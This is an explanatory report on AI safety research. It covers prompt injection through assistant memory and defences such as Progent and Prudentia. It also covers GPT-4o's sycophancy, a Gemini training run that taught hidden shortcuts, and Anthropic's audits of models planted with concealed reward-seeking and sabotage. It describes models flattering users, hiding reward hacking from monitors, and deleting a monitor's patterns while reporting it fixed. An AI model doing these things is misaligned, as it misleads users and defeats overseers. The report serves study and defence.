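An assistant with memory can act on hostile text long after reading it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) reports that Microsoft found companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages, so that a click would make an assistant remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft illustrates the danger with an imaginary finance chief who clicks such a button and, weeks later, signs a contract worth millions on the assistant's recommendation. By then, the page that planted the instruction is no longer in the prompt, so the analyst has to draw memory as a data store with a flow in and a flow out,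 and ask who wrote each entry.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) analyzes a case in which a dormant rule sits in many agents' memories until a later message activates it. No single part is catastrophic, because the harm requires the rule, the message, agents that can delete things, and backups that the same agents can reach. The rule stays in memory even if someone deletes the message or replaces the model.

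Hostile text might also spread from agent to agent. In a worked example with two classes of agent, neither class passes the text on often enough to sustain the spread alone. When the two classes can also infect each other, the number of affected agents grows by a factor of 1.092 per round. Isolating the agents and limiting what persists lowers the factor to 0.381, so the spread dies out. These numbers are illustrative. Matsuoka found no public record of an attack that combined all the parts, though each part had worked separately in experiments.

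### Restricting what untrusted text can trigger

If the model cannot reliably refuse hostile instructions, other software can limit what happens when it obeys them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which every piece of data carries two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything made from several pieces carries the restrictions of all of them. Text based partly on an untrusted email is untrusted, and if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one source while Bob, Carol and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carol may read the result. Before a tool sends data anywhere, a fixed rule checks that either the decision to send was based only on trusted data or every recipient is allowed to read what is sent.

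Neither condition held in EchoLeak, because the prompt contained a stranger's email and the attacker's server was not an allowed reader of the confidential files. The rule would have blocked the request, however persuasive the email was, if the designers had counted loading an image as sending data. A monitor that checked only Copilot's tool calls would not have detected the leak, because the model only wrote an answer.

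Such rules also block legitimate work. Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier designs of this kind cut the share of completed tasks by up to 30 per cent on AgentDojo, a standard set of office-like tasks for agents. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when planning. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer human approvals than FIDES, the system it builds on, and completed up to 9 per cent more tasks with no approval at all. One way it reduces approvals is by asking the user to vouch for a whole email, so that a ten-item to-do list needs one approval instead of ten. But if the user vouches for a hostile email, the agent may act on all of it. The experiment could not measure that risk, because it counted approvals without attacks and assumed that people would give them.

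The evidence on security is encouraging but thin. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers had also reported near-zero attack success rates for many filters and specially trained models. Attackers who knew the defences later got past most of a group of twelve more than 90 per cent of the time. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions, with both a standard attack and one written to defeat Progent. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

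| | Attack succeeds | Task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, attack written to defeat it | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The low figure in the last row may reflect a weak attack, since Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the injection as harmless also made the agent less likely to carry it out. The defence reduced the number of completed tasks by two-fifths and required about 15 times as many calls to the model. In one of the three groups of tasks, mostly office work such as reading a calendar, no attack succeeded even without a defence, because the small model only answered the question. That behaviour would not have protected Copilot, which leaked data while answering a question.

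*AgentDyn* (2026) tests defences on more open-ended tasks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it found that suitable permissions were hard to assign and that defences blocked too much. *AgentDyn* acknowledges that its attacks are weak against the newest models, so it is better evidence of how much defences get in users' way than of how well they stop attacks.

This approach doesn't work for some jobs. If a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting in it to the calendar, the agent can't do the job unless a stranger's text is allowed to trigger an action. Rules about actions also can't prevent a hostile document from producing a false summary that an employee then believes. Flaws like EchoLeak have also continued to appear. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes another command injection in the same product that could disclose information, which Microsoft had again fixed before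 telling its customers.

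## Flawed rewards in the training of ChatGPT and Gemini

A model can acquire a bad objective without any attacker, because training strengthens whatever behaviour the reward scores highly. The reward may measure the wrong thing, or developers may apply a sound reward to the wrong material. A model can also learn an unintended aim from a sound reward, if pursuing that aim earned the same score during training as pursuing the intended one. OpenAI and Google have each published an account of one of their own training errors.

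### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In about a year, OpenAI had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that for each update, developers train the model on examples of ideal answers and then refine it with several reward signals. These signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

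The April update made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please, at a time when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations and received lines celebrating hunger.

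OpenAI reversed the update within days:

- **24–25 April:** OpenAI released the update to users.
- **27 April:** It concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm.
- **28 April:** It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- **29 April:** It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).
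- **2 May:** It published the longer one.

In April, OpenAI said flatly that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model became insincere as a result. In May, it was more cautious and named several possible causes. The programmer Simon Willison criticised the April explanation as "relatively thin". In *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) compared the May explanation to a good postmortem of a service outage. The comparison is fair for OpenAI's account of its decisions, but its explanation of the cause is less complete.

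| Component | What OpenAI established | What it supposed |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate changes | The update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of data, among others, and each had looked beneficial alone | Each may have contributed to the flattery once they were combined |
| Reward from user ratings | OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks | The signal probably amplified the flattery, and the changes together weakened the main reward, which had held flattery in check |
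| Memory of past chats | It made flattery worse in some cases | OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect |
| Offline tests | Results generally looked good, and no launch test measured sycophancy | The tests were not broad or deep enough to catch it |
| Trial with users | The few users who tried the model seemed to like it | The trial lacked the right measures to reveal the problem |
| Expert testers | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off | They had noticed a real problem that the other tests missed |
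| Launch decision | OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response | It later judged this "the wrong call" |

The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, since the previous version gave more balanced answers. But OpenAI reversed every change at once, so the rollback cannot show which changes caused it.

Changes that are harmless on their own could combine in this way. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.20 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.08 points towards flattery. The frank answer still leads by 0.12 points after one change and by 0.04 after two, so a team that tested the changes singly or in pairs would approve them all. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.04, and training begins to favour it.

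OpenAI could look for the cause by training versions with some of the changes left out, but it reports no such experiment. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since three changes give eight combinations and ten give 1,024. Testing OpenAI's main suspicion would take one extra version, with only the user ratings left out.

### Why the checks did not stop the launch

OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users rather than flattery of people asking for advice. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Its tests for invented facts and deception served mainly to track progress, and a poor result would not usually have stopped a release. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

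The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same information as the new reward. OpenAI judged the trial by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, the reward trains the model to flatter, and the trial then counts the flattery as a success. People's taste for flattery is therefore a common cause of both the flawed reward and the trial's failure to catch it. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have fixed this problem.

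The expert testers used the model before launch, so their judgment did not depend on those clicks. Some worried about the change in its tone and style, though nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI then had to weigh their impressions against good test results and a successful trial.

OpenAI's decision to launch looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. Neither explanation includes how often testers had doubts about earlier updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about most updates, their doubts about this one would have been weak evidence of a fault. But OpenAI could have run a few days of targeted tests before deciding whether the doubts justified cancelling the launch.

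OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the only evidence is an expert's impression. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planning an early trial with volunteers. The volunteers' written comments could reveal something new, but their ratings alone would be open to the same error as before.

### An FMEA row for user ratings

An analyst could have used FMEA, the method applied earlier to an image generator's filters, to examine the new reward before launch. The entries and scores below are illustrative. The middle column shows how a reasonable analyst might have filled in the row in early April 2025, and the last column shows the row revised with what OpenAI knew a month later.

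| Field | Before launch | With hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Raise the score of helpful answers | Same |
| Failure mode | Pleasing answers score above accurate ones | Same |
| Cause | Users rate how an answer feels at the time | Same |
| Effect | The tone becomes irritating | The model encourages harmful plans and beliefs |
| Control | Trial with a small number of users | Same |
| Severity | 4 | 9 |
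| Occurrence | 5 | 8 |
| Detection | 3 | 9 |
| Risk priority number | 60 | 648 |

The analyst would probably have found the failure mode. OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the general problem is well known. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls user ratings a proxy for helpful conversation, meaning a measurable substitute that only partly tracks the real goal.

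The severity of flattery would have been harder to judge. OpenAI says personal advice was not a primary focus at the time and had only recently become such a common use of ChatGPT. An analyst thinking of users who wanted help with spreadsheets could reasonably have rated flattery a minor problem.

The row could have helped most through its detection score. An analyst who simply listed "user trial" as the check would have entered a low, reassuring number. Asking how the trial would show that users liked a bad answer would have made it clear that it couldn't, and that OpenAI had no separate test for sycophancy.

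One such test would have required no training. The team could have written pairs of answers with the same content, one of them flattering, and checked which one the user-rating reward scored higher. OpenAI later used a similar comparison to explain why its models kept mentioning goblins. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that OpenAI compared training outputs containing words such as "goblin" and "gremlin" with outputs without them. One reward, designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, gave higher scores to answers with these creatures than to otherwise similar answers. This is much stronger evidence about a cause than OpenAI gave for the flattery.

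FMEA would have been less useful for finding the combined effect. User ratings might have done little harm until the other changes weakened the main reward, and a row about the ratings alone would not have covered that. The analyst would have needed another row for the main reward, with the failure mode "other signals outweigh it". Even with both rows, the analysis would probably have exposed the missing test but not predicted how badly the model would flatter users. Somebody would also have needed the authority to delay the launch, since OpenAI went ahead despite a warning from its testers.

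### A penalty on Gemini's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this text, often called a chain of thought, for signs of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that only recognises the test cases and returns the expected results.

OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* found that a second model could catch such shortcuts far more effectively by reading the reasoning than by looking only at actions and answers. GPT-4o could do this for o3-mini, a stronger model. The paper also found that lowering the reward whenever the monitor found a shortcut could improve models under light training pressure, but under enough pressure they learned to hide their intentions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, therefore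 argues that developers should train only on the final output and never on the reasoning, which they need to detect misbehavior.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally broke this rule, because a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Penalising shortcuts was sensible, but the model could avoid some penalties by not mentioning the shortcut in its reasoning.

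Suppose, for illustration, that a shortcut earns 1 point before any penalty, an attempt to do the task properly earns 0.4 on average, and the penalty is 0.8. The grader catches 90 per cent of the shortcuts that the model mentions and 20 per cent of those it does not. A mentioned shortcut then earns 0.28 points on average and an unmentioned one earns 0.84, so training favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it. If the grader could not read the reasoning, it would catch 20 per cent in both cases and each shortcut would earn 0.84. Shortcuts would still earn more than proper attempts, but there would be no reward for hiding them. Moving the penalty to the right place would therefore solve only part of the problem, because the grader would also have to recognise shortcuts from the solution alone.

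### What Google's percentages measure

Dragan and Popa report that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the proportion taken without mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google's longer safety report describes the measurements more precisely, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

| Change during training | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 61 per cent fall | How often the model used words related to shortcuts |
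| 26 per cent rise | How often solutions had features associated with shortcuts |
| Rise from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent | The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention |

The last row shows that the model failed to mention 36.4 per cent of the shortcuts it took at the end of training. This figure is not the share of tasks on which it cheated.

The 61 per cent figure is also easy to misread as a fall in the number of shortcuts the model admitted to. If the model had first taken 100 shortcuts and mentioned about 89, a 61 per cent fall would leave about 35 mentioned. At the final mention rate of 63.6 per cent, the model would then have taken only about 54 shortcuts in all. Such a large drop in total shortcuts is implausible because signs of them in the model's solutions became more common.

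We can roughly estimate the change by assuming that the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent as the signs, from 100 to 126. The unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from 11 to 46, about four times as many, while the mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. On that assumption, the model's use of words associated with cheating fell much faster than the number of shortcuts it mentioned. The model may have described its shortcuts in blander terms, or written less about shortcuts it considered but did not take. A developer who monitored only the words would have seen a large improvement while the model was cheating more.

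Google also examined a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the grader. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused their fall in the first run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26 per cent rise in cheating. Rogero points out that training reinforces any shortcut that succeeds, so cheating could have increased without the misplaced penalty.

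The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so these percentages do not apply to Gemini 4 Argon or any other released version. Cheng adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. That ability could make its reasoning less trustworthy, but Google's figures do not show a link between the ability and this error.

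Other developers have made the same mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such accidents can lead people to miss a model's misbehaviour, or to see it and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional. Later models could partly inherit the problem if developers start their training on the affected reasoning. Redwood adds that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning when arguing that its models were safe.

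The damage may depend on the strength and duration of the misplaced reward. OpenAI also accidentally graded written reasoning and published an investigation. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research examined the evidence that this did not damage OpenAI's ability to monitor its models, and mostly agreed with the company's analysis. Google's small run therefore shows that the error can teach a model to leave things out, but not that it always will.

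The same caution applies to reports of progress. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A fall in cheating is more convincing if evaluators measure it from the models' actions rather than from the models' own accounts of them.

### Unintended aims

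The table below separates the three faults by what earned a high score during training.

| Fault | What training rewarded | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong measure | The unwanted behaviour scored higher than the wanted one | Change the measure or its weight | Ratings that favour flattery |
| Misplaced reward | A sound rule scored material it should not have touched | Restrict what the grader reads | The penalty on Gemini's reasoning |
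| Unintended aim | The wanted behaviour scored highest, but another aim earned the same score | Vary the training so that the two aims earn different scores | A scan reader that learns to recognise hospitals |

The GPT-4o update was probably a case of a wrong measure, although OpenAI never isolated the effect of the ratings. The evidence for a misplaced reward in Google's run is stronger, because the comparison run supports that explanation. Neither case is evidence that a model learned an unintended aim from a sound reward, because training directly rewarded the unwanted behaviour in Google's run and probably did so in the GPT-4o update.

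They also leave open what the models learned. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as an AI model's "single-minded" pursuit of human approval, which describes an aim. GPT-4o might have learned that aim, or it might have learned a collection of habits, such as praising every plan. Testing it with a user who would be delighted by harsh criticism could help tell these apart, because a model pursuing approval would criticise, while one with a habit of praise would keep praising. OpenAI describes no such test. Similarly, the model in Google's run may have learned to conceal its shortcuts, or it may only have stopped using words that had led to penalties.

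Rogero gives an example closer to a pure unintended aim. Researchers trained models to identify pneumonia in chest scans, but the models learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero classes this as reward hacking. But if the diagnoses used in training were correct, the score was accurate for each scan, and the fault lay in a collection of scans that let the models use the hospital to predict the disease. Using scans from hospitals with similar rates of pneumonia might have fixed this, but a more accurate score would not have.

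Even a planned experiment on a language model can be ambiguous. On its alignment blog, OpenAI imagines teaching a model that its grader prefers one style of code, after which the model adopts that style. The model might be trying to please the grader, it might have inferred that users like the style, or training might simply have primed it to use the style. The researchers therefore made the model choose between the grader and someone else, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership. Rogero reports that OpenAI's o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on. This is evidence that o3 learned an aim nobody intended, but not that it learned the aim from a sound reward, because its earlier training may have included graders that rewarded cheating.

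A flawed reward can also give a model aims that go well beyond the behaviour it rewarded. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat in training also became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitors and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed reduced this effect, though later work found gaps in the method. What a model learns from a reward therefore depends partly on how developers present the task, so investigators who review only the reward could miss these aims.

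Repairing the reward may also come too late for the next model. OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026 and removed the reward that favoured goblins, according to its *Where the goblins came from*. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model. A less conspicuous habit could have gone unnoticed unless someone looked for it in the finished model.

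## A hidden objective planted in a language model

Anthropic wanted to test whether researchers could discover a fault that a model had learned to hide. It trained a model with such a fault and asked other researchers to investigate, with the model itself as the suspect component. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) calls this kind of investigation an alignment audit.

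### Training a model to chase a score

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second AI that has learned to score answers as people would. Anthropic invented 52 errors that reward models might make. One was giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even recipes for omelettes. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-written documents that presented all 52 errors as fact, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

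This training could have taught the model only 47 separate habits. Anthropic therefore tested it on the five remaining errors, and it exploited errors it had never practised exploiting. Adding chocolate to recipes, recommending films and urging people to vote have little in common except that the model expected reward models to score them highly. The best explanation is that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores.

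This kind of training does not always produce such an aim. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. When they trained it on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, it exploited the five held-out errors. A version trained only to copy high-scoring answers generalised less well.

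At first, Anthropic's model readily disclosed that its objective was a high score. The researchers then trained it never to disclose this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such disclosures. Hiding the objective therefore became another way to get a high score, like adding the chocolate.

### Four teams and one model

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could use the model only through an API. After a period of open investigation, Anthropic showed the teams one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to explain its cause and list other bad behaviours that shared it.

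The three teams with full access succeeded, and the fourth failed. On the fastest team, a researcher found the crucial training documents after 90 minutes. Once a team had these documents, it could get the full list of errors by reading them or by asking the model about reward models.

Anthropic concludes that access to the training data was crucial. The way the three teams succeeded supports this, but three successes and one failure are weak evidence by themselves. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data. That team also lacked the weights, so the result can't separate the value of the data from the value of seeing inside the model.

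The teams used several techniques, and Anthropic studied some of them further after the game.

| Technique | What it turned up | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Oddities such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, with vague excuses | A common cause |
| Asking the model to rate its own character | A score of 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy | Whom it was trying to please |
| Writing the start of its answer for it | Occasional remarks that it should not mention reward models | The list of errors |
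| Having it write the user's messages as well | Pointed questions about its own behaviour | A reliable way to get them |
| Searching the training data by meaning | Documents describing the errors | Proof that they caused the behaviour |
| Examining its internal activity | Signs that it was drawing on those documents while it wrote a recipe | A test of cause and effect |

Having the model write the user's messages can expose what it was trained to conceal, because that training covered only its role as the assistant. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found that this technique revealed something about the errors in only 1.2 per cent of samples, while asking the model to complete a description of "the assistant" did so in 11.4 per cent. In their own Llama model, both techniques almost always failed after concealment training.

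*Split Personality Training* (2026) extends the idea by training a separate "honest persona" that can use the model's internal state but cannot affect its normal behaviour. On Anthropic's model, this persona detected concealed reward hacking with 96 per cent accuracy.

### Reading internal activity with a sparse autoencoder

While a language model processes a token, its activity at any one layer is a list of thousands of numbers. A single number rarely corresponds to one recognisable idea. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller, simpler network that researchers train to rewrite the list, x, as a sum of fixed patterns called features:

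x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern, and each f is a number, zero or higher, for how strongly that pattern is present. A common way to train the autoencoder is to minimise

(size of the error in x)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term keeps the sum close to the original activity. The second penalises active features, so most are zero at any moment. The researchers choose n, the number of features, and λ, which sets the balance between the two terms. They work out what a feature represents by reading the passages on which it is most active.

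The fastest team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and examined the features that it activated. One of these features was most active on training documents about reward-model errors. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar to the sentence located those documents equally well, since the sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving badly. This shared topic is a simpler explanation for the result than the team having extracted information that the model had learned but did not reveal in its answers.

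The omelette was a harder test because using the recipe as a search query turned up only other recipes. But while the model was writing the recipe, features for reward-model errors were active alongside the ones for cooking. Anthropic switched these features on and off and determined that they were causing the model to add chocolate. This is the strongest evidence in the experiment because it connects the documents to the behaviour, whereas finding the documents had shown only what the model might have learned.

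Anthropic's autoencoder had an advantage because its training data included the invented documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used a ready-made autoencoder that had not been trained on them. They still found a feature that was active both on the documents about the errors and when the Llama model exploited an error, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. But the researchers already knew the hidden objective, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't.

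OpenAI has also used autoencoders to investigate bad behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing compare a model before and after a harmful round of training to find the features whose activity changed most. The method requires an earlier version of the model that developers trust.

### Automated auditors

A human team can attempt a blind test only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but an AI agent can start each attempt without that knowledge. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes agents that attempted the original game and searched other models for ten planted behaviours.

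*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) then introduced a larger set of 56 models. The models combine 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a hidden preference for Russia's interests, with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. The test used three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones.

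| Test | Auditor | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The original game | One agent | 13% of runs |
| The original game | Many agents with pooled findings | 42% |
| Ten planted behaviours | An agent that holds many conversations | 7 of 10 |
| The 56 models | An agent that can only chat | 35.5% of runs |
| The 56 models | The same agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% |
| The hardest quarter of the 56 | The same agent, averaged over all tools | 22.2% |
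| Three saboteurs | An agent alone | 1 of 3 |
| Three saboteurs | A person working with the agent | 3 of 3 |

Pooling helped less than it might have. If each run had an independent 13 per cent chance of success, four runs would include at least one success about 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). So if Anthropic pooled many more than four, the agents probably tended to miss the same things, or some correct answers were lost in the pooling step. Anthropic reports that single agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. It also used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

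The 58 per cent also doesn't account for wrong guesses. The agent in *AuditBench* could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, so a success could include nine wrong ones. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the test could not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

Treutlein and colleagues did include harmless models. Their human auditor sorted all five models correctly within two hours, putting the probability of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each harmless model. The auditor still had some doubt about the harmless models, one of which had given a false report when acting as a monitor. False alarms can be much worse when someone tries to cause them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which human auditors wrongly flagged all three harmless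 models after their opponents had given the models distracting habits.

In the sabotage test, the agent held about 2,100 conversations with the models, and its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage. But for two of the saboteurs, the agent left this evidence out of its overall report, and their average scores were no worse than those of the harmless models. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

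In one case, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor deleted the patterns the monitor searched for and reported that the monitor was fixed. In another, a saboteur correctly refused an unauthorised order, but in its written reasoning it considered that the order might be a test and that refusing could win it more freedom for sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour. These models had no training in concealment, so the test provides little evidence about a saboteur that also hides its reasoning.

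Tools that read internal activity had mixed results in *AuditBench*. On the easiest models they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but on models with the stronger concealment training they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Autoencoders helped the agent identify one model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. With each of three other tools, the agent identified it in 14 or 15 runs.

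Another model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A stronger model might have inferred more from the same feature.

### Is a planted objective easier to find?

The main objection to all these tests is that researchers planted the objectives deliberately. An objective that arises in ordinary training may come from so many examples that no small set of documents explains it. Anthropic acknowledges this difference.

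There is good evidence that planting can leave obvious signs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 models before and after planting as they processed random web text. The differences often revealed the subject of the extra training, even though the text was unrelated. For example, the differences for a model trained on false facts about baking yielded words such as "culinary". Agents with this information were more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the model. Mixing ordinary text into the training removed most of the signs.

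Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven methods to plant harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit displayed it about equally often, but the habit was still far easier to detect in some models than in others. Habits worked into a normal stage of training were usually among the hardest to detect. The researchers also trained new models on the first models' answers. A tool that describes a model's internal activity in words identified the habit 16.3 per cent of the time in the new models, compared with 41.1 per cent in the first ones. Autoencoders gave little valid signal.

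Their results cast doubt on mixing in unrelated data as a simple remedy. Doing so made the habit harder to detect in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

Planting an objective can also make it artificially hard to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of these small models and found that crude training had damaged some of them. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more clearly one tool could read its habit, with a correlation of 0.76. This suggests that a more realistic model is not always harder to audit, though it does not prove that the damage hid the habits. Anthropic's model was also trained to keep its objective secret. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o was not trained to hide its flattery, which users could see in ordinary conversations.

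Researchers have had some success identifying objectives that nobody planted. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) trained a model with an existing reward model for helpfulness, which can accidentally reward bad behaviour. An automated method identified a bad objective, such as greater willingness to discuss illegal acts, in 58.8 per cent of trials, compared with none for the simplest alternative.

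In a case like that, however, nobody has a complete list of what the model learned, so nobody can count what the method missed. This is the best reply to the objection, because researchers who plant an objective know what there is to find. Without that knowledge, an auditor who finds nothing cannot tell whether the model is sound or the search failed. The success rates still poorly predict how auditors would do on ordinary faults. Even the ranking of the tools changes with how researchers plant the behaviour, so success on only one kind of planted model is weak evidence that a tool works on others.

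### Why a feature is not a component

A suspicious feature differs from a faulty valve because no engineer decided what the feature is for or where it begins and ends. Training shaped the model's activity, and the autoencoder then divided that activity into features.

Another autoencoder may divide the same model's internal activity into different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only their random starting values. In one test with about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent were shared.

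The number of features in a sparse autoencoder also affects what those features represent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that features of a large autoencoder often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. A hypothetical feature for chocolate cake recipes might break down into one for chocolate and one for recipes. The smaller autoencoder also misses some things that the larger one finds, so neither gives a complete list of basic parts.

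*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial defence. The features that reappear from one autoencoder to the next carry most of the useful information. The others differ individually but tend to fall within the same regions of the model's activity. Similarly, two correct descriptions of where a place is can have different parts. One person might say it is 3 kilometres east and 4 kilometres north, and another that it is 5 kilometres along a straight road.

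This is a serious problem for hazard analysis. If an analyst used features as the basic events of a fault tree, a second autoencoder could produce different events and therefore different cut sets. The analyst also could not fill in the first column of an FMEA, which states each component's purpose. The feature that accompanied the Llama model's exploits, for example, had mainly responded to chemistry and other technical text in the original model. Neither role was its purpose, so the analyst would have no standard for deciding whether it had failed.

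A feature can still be useful evidence of where a fault lies. In Anthropic's game, the fastest team used the features to find a set of training documents. Those documents are a component in the ordinary sense, because people put them into the training data and could take them out, retrain the model and see whether it still puts chocolate in omelettes.

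## Finding the decisive mistake in failed agent runs

When a team of AI agents fails a task, developers usually have a trace, the step-by-step record of what each agent received and did. They still have to work out which agent and which step caused the failure, which researchers call failure attribution.

An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that an agent can instead fail silently, after an early bad decision whose consequences appear only many steps later. An agent's records can also be very long. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the investigation after an agent running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Investigators recovered and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and each reading turned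 up evidence missed in earlier ones.

### The Who&When benchmark

Who&When, published in 2025, was the first benchmark for failure attribution in teams of language models. It contains 184 failed runs on tasks that mostly required agents to gather and combine information from several sources. Fifty-eight of the runs come from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialist agents. The other 126 come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task.

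Experts labelled each run with one agent and one step, the decisive error. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the definition out formally. Imagine going back to step i, correcting what the agent did there and letting the run continue. The decisive step is the earliest one where this would turn failure into success:

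i* = min{i : correcting step i would rescue the run}

The experts judged this by reading the traces, without re-running the teams.

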